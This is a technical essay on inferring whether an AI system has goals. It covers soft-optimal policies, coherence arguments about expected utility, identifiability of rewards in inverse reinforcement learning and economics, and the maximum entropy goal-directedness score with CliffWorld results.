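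But the 180 favours one set of probabilities over another, and a stored table with the same probabilities would fit the strings equally well. To infer goals, we also need to know how often systems with and without goals would have these probabilities. Suppose we had good reason to think that 1 in 10 goal-directed generators pursue this reward and so have these probabilities, that no other goal-directed generators have them, and that only 1 in 1,000 generators without goals do. Finding these probabilities would then multiply the odds of goals by 100. These numbers are invented, but an argument from the reward to goals needs estimates of both rates. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (dx26, 2024) works on a related quantity, defining a policy's coherence by how likely the policy is to have come from a particular sampling procedure.

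We get the log-probability reward by measuring the policy's probabilities and taking their logarithms, so it would have matched whatever policy we measured. It therefore can't serve as the named reward.

### The older argument about utility

Researchers had a similar dispute about ordinary expected utility. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The dispute was about *coherence arguments*, which try to show that anyone who doesn't choose this way can lose things they value and get nothing in return.

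AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates coherence arguments with someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, they will pay a little each time to swap it for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, which leaves them with an apple again and less money.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out how one gets from such cases to a prediction about advanced AI. The prediction rests on a theorem about preferences between gambles. It has four conditions:

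- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is too low.
- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both options doesn't reverse a preference.

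An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Breaking any of them supposedly exposes an agent to a sure loss, which a highly capable system would avoid, so such a system would behave as if it maximises expected utility. People who worried about advanced AI often also concluded from this that such a system would pursue goals.

The argument has trouble before that last step. Bales points out that nobody has found a sure-loss argument for continuity. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that Dutch book arguments, which derive sure losses from badly matched bets, restrict only degrees of belief, not preferences. Shah's objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, applies even if the system does behave as if it maximises expected utility. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises the utility function that assigns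 1 to whatever it in fact does after each possible history and 0 to anything else, yet it plainly isn't pursuing a goal in the sense that made people worry.

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) defends Shah's conclusion. In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends only on which city the traveller is in, this looks like the fruit swapper's mistake. If it depends on the whole course of events, the traveller may just like going round in a circle. Ngo then argues that the trip can make sense even if utility depends only on momentary states of the world. The traveller comes back older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, so the final state differs from the first. Ngo later said he was no longer confident that the essay's two definitions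 of coherence were useful, though he still agreed with its general argument.

### How the soft case differs

Under ordinary optimality, a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Grace mentions that the twitching robot could be explained this way, as indifferent between all outcomes. But a constant reward explains the twitching no better than it explains lying still, and it contains no information about the robot.

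Shah's 1-or-0 function does better than a constant reward for a deterministic robot, since any other behaviour scores less. But a full-support policy might take any action, so if we give 1 to every action it might take, the reward is constant again.

Soft optimality has no such ties, because each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy in a process that ends or has discounting. A constant reward on the two-letter strings makes every string come up 25% of the time, so it doesn't fit a generator with any other percentages. The log-probability reward of the word-pair table gives "dog" exactly 60% and "cat" exactly 30%. This looks much more like a discovery than the constant reward did, since the reward could have given the wrong percentages and didn't.

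The fit is exact because the reward is the policy in another form. We took the logarithm of each probability, and the softmax exponentiates it again. The two-letter generator's policy has three free probabilities: A as the first letter, A after an A, and A after a B. A reward table has six entries, one for each letter in each state. The three extra numbers correspond to the values v at the start, after A and after B, which we can choose freely. With six adjustable numbers to fit three probabilities, an exact fit is unsurprising.

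The construction also can't predict anything we haven't measured. Suppose we have observed only first letters, and found that the generator writes A 80% of the time. That gives us the log-probability rewards for the first letter, but not for the second. We would need the second letter's probabilities to compute its rewards, so the rewards can't help us predict those probabilities.

Bales treats usefulness for prediction as a separate premise of the utility argument. He distinguishes the claim that a system explicitly calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it behaves as if it did, whatever its internal structure. He works with the weaker claim because it is enough for prediction, then asks whether it does help us predict what the system will do. Knowing only that a system is soft-optimal for some unspecified reward doesn't help us predict what it will do.

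### Defining goals by prediction

One reply to Shah accepts that every system maximises something, but says we should call a system goal-directed only when treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. A weak chess player predicts a strong chess program better by asking which move would help the program win than by working through its code by hand. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the world, lists the consequences of each possible movement and picks the one with a utility of 1 takes many more steps to reach the same prediction.

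This standard gives the right answer for the word-pair table. To predict the table's behaviour from its log-probability rewards, we would have to store one number for each pair of words and exponentiate it to get the probability. Storing the probabilities directly takes as many numbers and skips that step. The same is true of any full-support policy, including that of a system with goals. A description in terms of goals can be the best one only if it uses a different reward, such as winning at chess, that is easier to state than the behaviour it predicts.

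However, the word "best" is ambiguous. If it means the best description a particular person can manage, then whether a system has goals depends on what that person knows. Someone with no idea how a laptop works may predict it best by supposing that it wants to be difficult. This would reflect the person's ignorance and give no reason to expect the laptop to pursue anything in a new situation. The standard is more useful if it compares all possible descriptions, but it then requires a way to measure their length.

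Shah doesn't claim to have a precise definition either. His earlier post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts an agent as goal-directed if it searches over actions and chooses the one that does best by some measure of goodness, with exceptions such as an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A. The argument about soft optimality doesn't need a precise definition, because a die and a word-pair table aren't goal-directed under any useful one.

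### Coherence as a pressure

One of Grace's two objections to Shah is that he argues about logical implication when what matters is probability. A theory can allow every possible behaviour and still make some behaviours much more likely than others. Any sequence of actions fits some utility function, but this shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of any sequence to zero.

This is a fair criticism of an argument that considers only implication. It doesn't affect the argument from the likelihood ratio, which is already about probabilities. Grace is considering the hypothesis that a system really has consistent preferences, and that hypothesis may well make some behaviour more likely. Being soft-optimal for some reward is a much weaker property, which every full-support system has whether or not it has preferences.

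Her other objection is that behaviour which looks coherent from outside can come from conflicting preferences. She imagines a shopping assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. This looks coherent if we suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

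She compares it to two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace concludes that incoherent systems are under some pressure to become coherent, and that this probably makes them more goal-directed. The pressure can come from the system itself, from its makers, or from competition with more coherent systems. If a creature trades a red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones, she expects it to settle on about 12, not to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. Utility functions that the twitching robot maximizes are possible, but few processes that make a system more coherent would produce them.

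This seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but it needs preferences to begin with, as Grace acknowledges.

She writes that it isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply to a creature that has only a tendency to behave in certain ways. AI Impacts adds that, to reform itself, a system must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a likely loss large enough to matter, be motivated by the prospect of that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. A word-pair table meets none of these conditions.

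In a comment replying to Grace on her essay, Shah said that the argument for coherence works if we assume that a system cares about things and that those things are probably simple. He objected only to deriving the caring from the system's intelligence. Grace suggested distinguishing a system that weakly has goals, in that outcomes have some influence on its decisions, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might push a system from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed, and said he doubted the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, cared about anything.

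Some defenders of coherence arguments say the arguments were only ever about agents that already have goals, and that expected utility is the right mathematics for such agents. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone infer goals from soft optimality. Even if every system with goals were soft-optimal for some reward, the likelihood ratio would also depend on what fraction of systems without goals are soft-optimal for some reward.

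### Utility and health points

Ngo thought Grace had left out a more basic problem, which is that nobody yet knows what it means for a real system, as opposed to one in a formal model, to maximise expected utility. If a utility function is just a summary of behaviour, every agent maximises one. Grace avoids this by appealing to internal preferences, but in the footnote explaining them she falls back on a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

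He compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use such points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help, but it would be a bad guide to building an artificial liver, because health points don't describe the cells and metabolic pathways that a healthy liver depends on.

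Ngo's objection applies directly to the log-probability reward, because that reward depends only on behaviour. Pointing to the logits doesn't answer the objection, even though the network computes them internally and we can read them off. They are the last numbers before the output, and apart from the arbitrary constant in each state, they add no information to the probabilities. A network with random weights also has logits, so finding them does not show that a network has a preference.

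### What a full policy leaves open

Considering what a system would do, as well as what it actually did, doesn't remove the problem. Shah accepts that utility maximisation is no longer vacuous once we specify how a system would behave in circumstances that never arose. But a policy already gives the probability of every action in every state, including states the system will never reach, and the theorem still gives a reward for which the whole policy is soft-optimal. This is possible because the reward may depend on both the state and the action, so each probability has its own reward to account for it.

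The fruit swapper example shows that more is needed. Suppose the swapper chooses randomly, taking an apple over a pear 80% of the time, a pear over a quince 80% of the time, and a quince over an apple 80% of the time. Treat each offer as a separate state that ends after one choice, with λ = 1. If the reward may depend on the offer, these circular choices are soft-optimal for a reward that gives log 0.8 to the likelier fruit in each state and log 0.2 to the other.

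Now suppose the reward can depend only on which fruit the person ends up with. Odds of 4 to 1 then mean that an apple is worth log 4, or 1.39, more than a pear. Likewise, a pear must be worth 1.39 more than a quince, and a quince 1.39 more than an apple. An apple would then be worth 4.16 more than itself, so no such reward exists. The restriction also lets us predict choices. If a person picks apples over pears 80% of the time and pears over quinces 80% of the time, they must pick an apple over a quince at odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time.

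Passing this test wouldn't show that somebody has goals. A machine would also pass if it drew lots with 16 tickets for an apple, 4 for a pear and 1 for a quince, leaving out any fruit not on offer. But it is now possible to fail, so passing can be evidence of goals. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems without goals would pass.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* assumes deterministic transitions and gives value only to the final state. In text generation, every full-support policy is still soft-optimal for some reward given only at the end. Restricting the reward in this way rules out policies only if different texts count as the same outcome. For example, the generator that writes A first 80% of the time produces AB 40% of the time and BA 18% of the time. If the reward depends only on the number of As in a string, AB and BA have the same reward and should be equally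 likely, so no reward of this kind makes the generator soft-optimal.

A policy doesn't determine which outcomes count as the same, so whoever interprets it has to decide. Ngo notes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that no coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares about the exact timing of rustling leaves. Counting only momentary states as outcomes would also exclude some ordinary goals. A writer might want at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand, and the state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to tell whether that happened. Ngo therefore prefers to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk about goal-directedness instead, while admitting that it is subjective. A less subjective test would be to change what the actions lead to, keep the reward fixed, and check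 whether the choices change as that reward predicts.

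## Which rewards fit the policy, and what a second environment can settle

A policy observed in a single environment determines only part of the reward. In a decision process with n states and k actions in each state, a reward is a list of nk numbers. A policy has k probabilities in each state, but they sum to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent, which makes n(k − 1) for the whole policy. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues identify these with the values v(s), which we can choose arbitrarily in their construction.

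Once we choose v, exactly one reward fits, and finding it uses every observation, so none is left to test it. For the same reason, a straight line fits any two points, and only a third point could show that the data don't lie on a line.

Cao and colleagues saw this in a numerical experiment. They generated a random reward for a process with 10 states and 5 actions, computed the soft-optimal policy at a discount factor of 0.95, and searched for a reward that would reproduce it. The reward has 50 numbers, but the policy has only 40 independent probabilities. From six random starting points, the search found rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly but did not recover the original reward. More data wouldn't have helped, because the search already used the exact policy and transitions.

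Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one free number per state lets us choose any reward for every token except the end token. This is because each token that continues the text leads to its own state, which has its own free value. We could give one point per letter, for example, and adjust the reward for the end token to compensate. Without discounting, the policy fixes only the difference in total reward between complete texts, which is λ times the difference between their log-probabilities.

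### The same gap in economics

Economists found the same gap when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. A *dynamic discrete choice* model describes someone who repeatedly picks from a short list of options, where each choice affects what comes later. A worker deciding each year whether to retire is a typical case. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) analyses a version in which each option has a utility that depends on circumstances the economist can observe, plus a random shock that only the worker sees. The worker always takes the best option after accounting for the shocks, so the choices look random only to the economist.

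The worker in this model never randomises and earns no bonus for randomness, but can have the same choice probabilities as an agent that earns such a bonus. This happens if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and scale λ. The choice probabilities are then a softmax, and the expected value of the best option is the soft value.

Assuming a different shock distribution changes the utilities inferred from the same choices. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, choosing one of two options 80% of the time implies a utility gap of 1.39. If the difference between the two shocks follows a standard normal distribution instead, the gap is 0.84. For a 99% choice, the two gaps are 4.60 and 2.33. The ratio between the gaps rises from about 1.65 to about 2, so the two sets of utilities differ by more than a change of units.

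Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to work back from choice probabilities to differences in value between options, given the distribution of the shocks. Rust stated in 1994 that choices alone don't determine the utilities. Building on both results, Magnac and Thesmar used a two-period model to work out exactly what else must be specified: the discount factor, the shock distribution, and current and future preferences for one reference option. For any choice of these, exactly one set of current utilities for the other options fits the data. A different choice gives different utilities that fit equally well. The preferences for the reference option play the same role as v in the construction of Cao and colleagues.

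When choices affect later states, the inferred rewards depend on which option is used as the reference and given zero reward everywhere. The generator from the earlier two-step example, with λ = γ = 1, writes A first 80% of the time, either letter equally often after an A, and A 90% of the time after a B. If B earns zero in every state, the reward for writing A first must be 3.00 higher than the reward for writing B first. If A earns zero in every state, the difference is only 0.80. Both rewards fit the policy exactly.

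Magnac and Thesmar point out that in a one-off choice, we can work out the difference in utility between two options if we know the distribution of the shocks. When more choices follow, we also need the value of what comes after the reference option. Without that value, we can still use the data to compare choosing some option now and the reference option next with choosing the reference option both times. If the option is A and the reference is B, these two plans are the strings AB and BB. The generator writes AB 40% of the time and BB 2% of the time, so AB's total reward is higher by log 20, or 3.00, under every reward that fits.

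Economists want the utilities so they can predict what people will do after the rules change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial transactions. Knowing how investors trade today is not enough to predict the tax's effect, because the tax changes the situation they are responding to.

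A related problem came up in game theory. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player chooses the move that looks best after random errors are added to the payoffs, and takes into account that the other players do the same. The concept became popular partly because it fitted how people played in laboratory games. But in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that it can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game (one defined by a table of payoffs for every combination of strategies), so a good fit alone is no evidence for it.

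In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, so we can only adjust the errors to fit the behaviour. Suppose a player offered $1 or $2 takes the $1 nine times out of ten. We can assume that an error makes the $1 look $1.50 better relative to the $2 on those nine occasions, and $13.50 worse on the tenth. This error averages zero and accounts for the behaviour exactly. If we fix the distribution of the errors before looking at the data, the theory can fail.

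### Temperature, discounting and logit offsets

The count of n free numbers assumes that the temperature λ and the discount factor are known, but for an unknown agent they are free too. Doubling λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so a policy that spreads its probability widely may come from weak rewards or from a strong preference for randomness.

Varying a language model's sampling temperature generally doesn't settle λ, because an agent with a fixed reward would respond differently to a change in its own λ. In this report's first example, writing A first earns 1 and writing A after a B earns 2. At λ = 1, the soft-optimal generator begins with B 61% of the time. If we keep its logits and sample at a temperature of 2, it begins with B 55.4% of the time. An agent with the same reward and λ = 2 would begin with B only 53.0% of the time, because a larger entropy bonus also changes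 the value of later choices. Potential shaping doesn't change the 53.0%, so no reward that fits at λ = 1 gives 55.4% at λ = 2. If we treat the sampling temperature as λ, the implied reward therefore generally changes whenever someone adjusts the temperature.

The discount factor is just as hard to identify from behaviour. Someone who saves money may be patient, or may simply enjoy saving. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with proving that every dynamic choice model is observationally equivalent to one in which people ignore the future. The log-probability reward gives the soft-optimal version of this result, since an agent that maximises it never has to look ahead.

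Applied researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance, according to Abbring and Daljord (2020). Another approach is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some circumstance affects what follows a choice but not its immediate utility. For example, one might assume that the date a pension begins doesn't affect how pleasant today's work is. Abbring and Daljord find that such a restriction doesn't generally single out one discount factor, but it does rule out some patterns of choice that the unrestricted model allows, so the data can contradict it.

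A language model's logits also have an offset, an arbitrary constant in each state that the usual *cross-entropy* loss of next-token training ignores. To keep training numerically stable, some developers add a small penalty on the square of the log partition function, which is smallest when that function is zero. The logits then equal the log-probabilities, and reading them as Q-values at λ = 1 gives v = 0 and the log-probability reward. With other offsets, the same policy can imply a reward that requires looking far ahead. A choice developers made for numerical reasons can therefore affect whether the logits appear to describe a far-sighted agent.

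Even the count of one free number per state depends on which entropy bonus is used. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that other bonuses can leave more of the reward undetermined. Under sparse Tsallis entropy, for instance, the best policy may give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. We then learn only that such an action is bad enough to avoid, because lowering its reward further would not change the policy.

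Constraints add to the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider an agent that must keep some expected cost below a limit. Under mild conditions, it behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward is lower by a multiple of that cost. For example, a driver who obeys the speed limit because it is the law may drive just like one who dislikes speed.

### A second environment

Now suppose we observe the same agent in a second environment, with the same states, actions and rewards but different transitions or a different discount factor. Write π̃, ṽ, γ̃ and Ẽ for the policy, soft value, discount factor and average over next states in the second environment. The reward must satisfy the formula of Cao and colleagues in both environments, and subtracting one version from the other removes it:

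λ log( π(a|s)/π̃(a|s) ) = γE[v(s′)] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s)

We can observe the left-hand side. The right-hand side contains 2n unknown values, and there are nk equations, one for each state and action. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. (This holds for the endless, discounted processes that the theorem covers. In undiscounted texts of varying length, a constant reward per token would favour longer or shorter texts.) Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if this is the only degree of freedom left.

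By their Theorem 2, in a value-distinguishing pair of environments, either no common reward exists or the two policies determine it up to a constant. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 equations in 20 unknowns, of which 19 can be determined. That leaves 31 equations to test whether a common reward exists, whereas a single environment leaves none.

Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second policy, soft-optimal for the same reward but at a discount factor of 0.25. The search now recovered the original reward up to a constant from all six starting points. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth as large as the error with a single policy.

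Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour care mostly about the case where the reward is determined. Rolland and colleagues state that their work, like the field in general, assumes that the observed agent is optimising some reward. But for deciding whether a system has goals, it matters more that the equations can have no solution. Every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward, but there may be no single reward for which two given policies are both soft-optimal.

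The word-pair table passes this test. It writes "dog" after "the" 60% of the time whatever that leads to, so π and π̃ are equal. Setting v and ṽ to zero then solves every equation, and the common reward is the log-probability reward. Rewards that require looking ahead fit just as well in one environment, but two sufficiently different environments rule them all out, leaving a reward under which no state is worth more than any other. So a common reward is not enough for goals, and we also have to check whether it gives the agent a reason to prefer some states to others.

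### Swapping two destinations

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which leads to state X, and action B, which leads to state Y. It then makes a few more choices before the process ends. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the log odds of A over B equal the difference between their soft Q-values. That difference is the sum of the difference between the rewards for the two actions (the action gap) and the difference between the soft values of X and Y (the value gap).

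Suppose the agent chooses A 80% of the time. The action gap and the value gap then add up to log 4, or about 1.386, but we can't tell how much each contributes. If we swap the destinations, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X, the action gap stays the same and the value gap changes sign. The log-odds of choosing A are then the action gap minus the value gap, so we can solve for both gaps by observing how often the agent chooses A after the swap.

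| Probability of A after the swap | Action gap | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.386 |
| 60% | 0.896 | 0.490 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.792 | −0.405 |

If the probability of A falls to 20% after the swap, the agent values only the destination, like someone who uses the left door because the kitchen is behind it and switches doors when the rooms change places. If it stays at 80%, the agent values only the action. At 60%, it values both. At 90%, it prefers Y to X, but it likes A enough that it usually chose A before the swap, even though A then led to X.

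Any probability after the swap fits some pair of gaps, because there are two observations and two unknowns. We can use the swap to infer what the agent values, but we need a third observation to refute a common reward. For example, we could make both actions lead to X, which leaves only the action gap. Under a common reward, the agent that chose A 60% of the time after the swap should now choose A 71% of the time. If it chooses A 50% of the time instead, no common reward exists.

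We could also look at what the agent does in X. Suppose it took one of two actions there 70% of the time before the swap and only 50% of the time afterwards. The swap changed neither X nor anything that follows it, so under a fixed reward the Q-values in X must be the same as before, and no single reward can explain the agent's behavior both before and after the swap. This reasoning requires that X never leads back to the start, because the swap can change the value of being at the start. In the 60% case that value drops from 1.61 to 1.41 if we count B's reward and Y's value as zero. If the agent could return to the start from X, such a drop could change the Q-values in X too.

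A change in the temperature λ might explain some apparent failures. If the probability of one option in the last choice in X falls from 70% to 60%, roughly doubling λ would explain it. But a higher λ pushes the probabilities in every last choice with two options towards 50%, so it couldn't also explain a rise from 70% to 80% in another last choice.

This swap doesn't satisfy the condition in Theorem 2, because it affects only one state. It shows how much more X is worth than Y, but not whether the difference comes from the first choice in X or the last. To determine the whole reward, we'd have to change transitions at other states too.

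The agent also has to know about the swap. Theorem 2 assumes that each policy is soft-optimal for its own environment, and Magnac and Thesmar similarly assume that people's expectations match the true transition probabilities. An agent that values X but doesn't know about the swap will keep choosing A 80% of the time, and we would wrongly conclude that it values A. An agent that knows about the swap but plans badly could also mislead us.

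### More environments and limited data

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly because it refers to every possible pair of value functions. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent test, which uses the rank of the matrix of coefficients of the unknown values. The rank is the number of independent equations. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. With three environments the required rank is 3n − 1, and the test extends in the same way to any number of environments.

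They tried it on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares where an agent's moves sometimes go astray, observing the agent at two error rates, 0.4 and 0.2, was enough to determine the reward. Varying the discount factor at a fixed error rate was also enough.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the transitions, and even a small error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a version of their condition with a safety margin. If the estimated matrix passes by that margin, the true transitions are guaranteed to satisfy the original condition. Cao and colleagues likewise note that even when their theorem's equations have a single solution, it may be very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies.

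But for some processes, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. An agent might value a north wind, but it can't make the wind blow, so a reward for north winds raises the score of every policy equally and never affects a choice.

We may still be able to predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment without knowing the whole reward. In the swap example, we needed only the action gap to predict 71%. Rolland and colleagues derive another rank test, which checks whether observing the agent in the new environment would reveal more about the reward. If it wouldn't, every reward that fits the observations so far gives the same policy there. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing agents under four wind distributions was enough to predict the best policy under any other,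 even though the reward remained undetermined. The same was true of a model of a firm's investment decisions. With 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552, well short of the required 799, but two environments with mild productivity shocks were enough to predict the firm's behaviour under much larger shocks.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour want a reward that predicts behaviour under new transitions in general, and they find that this requires knowing the reward up to a constant. The test of Rolland and colleagues concerns one particular new environment, so the two results need not conflict.

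All of these results assume that the policies are known. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* studies how much data it takes to estimate a reward from an agent observed in a single environment. Since many rewards fit, it chooses the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the agent visits. For a fair die that rolls forever, with a single state, this rule gives every face a reward of zero. The paper presents the rule as a way to select a representative reward, and doesn't claim that it reveals which reward the agent really has.

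Its estimator first fits the policy and then computes the chosen reward. If the soft Q-values vary smoothly with the state, the squared error after N observations shrinks roughly in proportion to

N^(−2β/(2β+d)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and β here measures smoothness, not temperature. The paper also proves that when v is fixed in advance, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With β = 1 and two dimensions, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data. With 20 dimensions it takes about 2,000 times as much. And even unlimited data would give us only the reward that the rule selects. The other rewards would fit the policy equally well.

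### Why text needs tools for this test

An experimenter cannot swap destinations in pure text generation. Writing "dog" after "the" always produces "the dog". A prompt that describes a world where words have different effects doesn't change this, since each new token is still added to the end of the text. Both environments would have the same transitions, so we would learn nothing new from observing the second.

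In some processes, a deadline can replace a second environment. An agent with one step left has less of a future to consider than one in the same state with five left. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't depend on the step number, comparing the two agents' policies can determine the reward up to a constant. However, the agent must be able to reach every state after the same number of steps. Ordinary text generation fails this condition because a text of five tokens exists only after five steps.

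Tool use is different because the environment also adds to the text. Suppose a language model can call two commands, fetch_1 and fetch_2. One returns a document it needs for its task, and the other returns an irrelevant one. An experimenter can swap the documents without changing the commands. If the model called fetch_1 80% of the time before the swap and 20% afterwards, its choice depends on what the command returns. If it still calls fetch_1 80% of the time, it may just favour that command. A conversation also allows such changes, since the next state depends on the other person's reply.

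But the model can get information about the exchange only through its text. With fixed weights, a network gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. If the prompt doesn't mention the exchange, the probabilities for the model's first choice can't change, whatever its goals are. The experimenter has to describe the commands in the prompt, or let the model try them first and see the results in its text. Even if the model responded to the new description, that wouldn't show which mechanism inside the network produced the response.

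Once the prompt contains this information, the two situations are different states in the token-level decision process. A reward can then give fetch_1 log 0.8 when the prompt describes the original arrangement and log 0.2 when it describes the exchange. This is the log-probability reward again, which fits whatever the model does. To make the claim falsifiable, we have to require that calling fetch_1 earns the same reward under both descriptions, and that receiving the useful document is worth the same in both.

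## Limiting the rewards allowed so that the claim can fail

Requiring a command to earn the same reward under two prompts limits what the reward may depend on. We can also let the reward depend only on certain outcomes, or prefer rewards with short descriptions. A limit is useful only if it excludes or penalises the log-probability reward, because that reward fits every full-support policy.

### Scoring a policy by how well a goal predicts it

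MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn soft optimality into a score. Like the reply to Shah, they judge goals by how well they predict behaviour, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a policy's choices by supposing that it pursues a given reward than by guessing at random. It takes four steps to compute:

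1. Choose the decisions to explain and the outcomes that the reward may depend on, and pick a reward on those outcomes.
2. For every level of expected reward that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies for that reward, one for each temperature λ.
3. Among them, find the policy π_λ that gives the observed choices the highest average log-probability.
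4. Subtract the average log-probability that uniform guessing would give them.

With k actions in every state, the score is

MEG(π) = max_λ E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_λ(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/k) ) ].

The maximum also covers negative temperatures, at which the agent tries to get as little reward as possible. If we don't know which reward to test, we take the highest score across all rewards on the chosen outcomes.

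In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. It notices where the cheese is and runs towards it 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At a temperature of 1.44, the soft-optimal policy also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, so it predicts the mouse as well as possible, with an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability ½ gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

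Another mouse always runs left. A soft-optimal mouse runs towards the cheese with the same probability p whichever side the cheese is on. The predicted probability of running left is therefore p when the cheese is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, each half the time. The best value of p is ½, which is no better than guessing, so the score is 0 and the claim that the mouse pursues or avoids cheese fails. A reward for running left would predict this mouse perfectly, but step 1 allowed only rewards that depend on getting the cheese.

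The score does not depend on the scale of the reward, because doubling the reward doubles the best temperature. The score is zero for any outcome that the policy can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 nats per run, 20 runs would typically multiply the odds against a coin-flipping mouse by about 47.

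### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff, which runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

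For each policy, they computed one score for this reward and another for the best reward they could find that depends only on the agent's square. They searched for that reward by training a small neural network to represent it. In a grid, no reward of this kind can exactly match some policies, because a policy with four moves in each of 40 squares has 120 independent probabilities, while a reward on squares has only 40 numbers.

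The policies in the first experiment were optimal apart from a fixed share of random moves.

| Random moves | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become more random, as a measure of goal-directedness should. But the score for the environment's reward is already very low at 10% randomness, when the agent still makes the best move most of the time. In the second experiment, a fully optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8. The early drop probably occurs because a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while these policies make mistakes just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that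 we have the wrong model of the agent's mistakes, even if we have the right goal.

In the second experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

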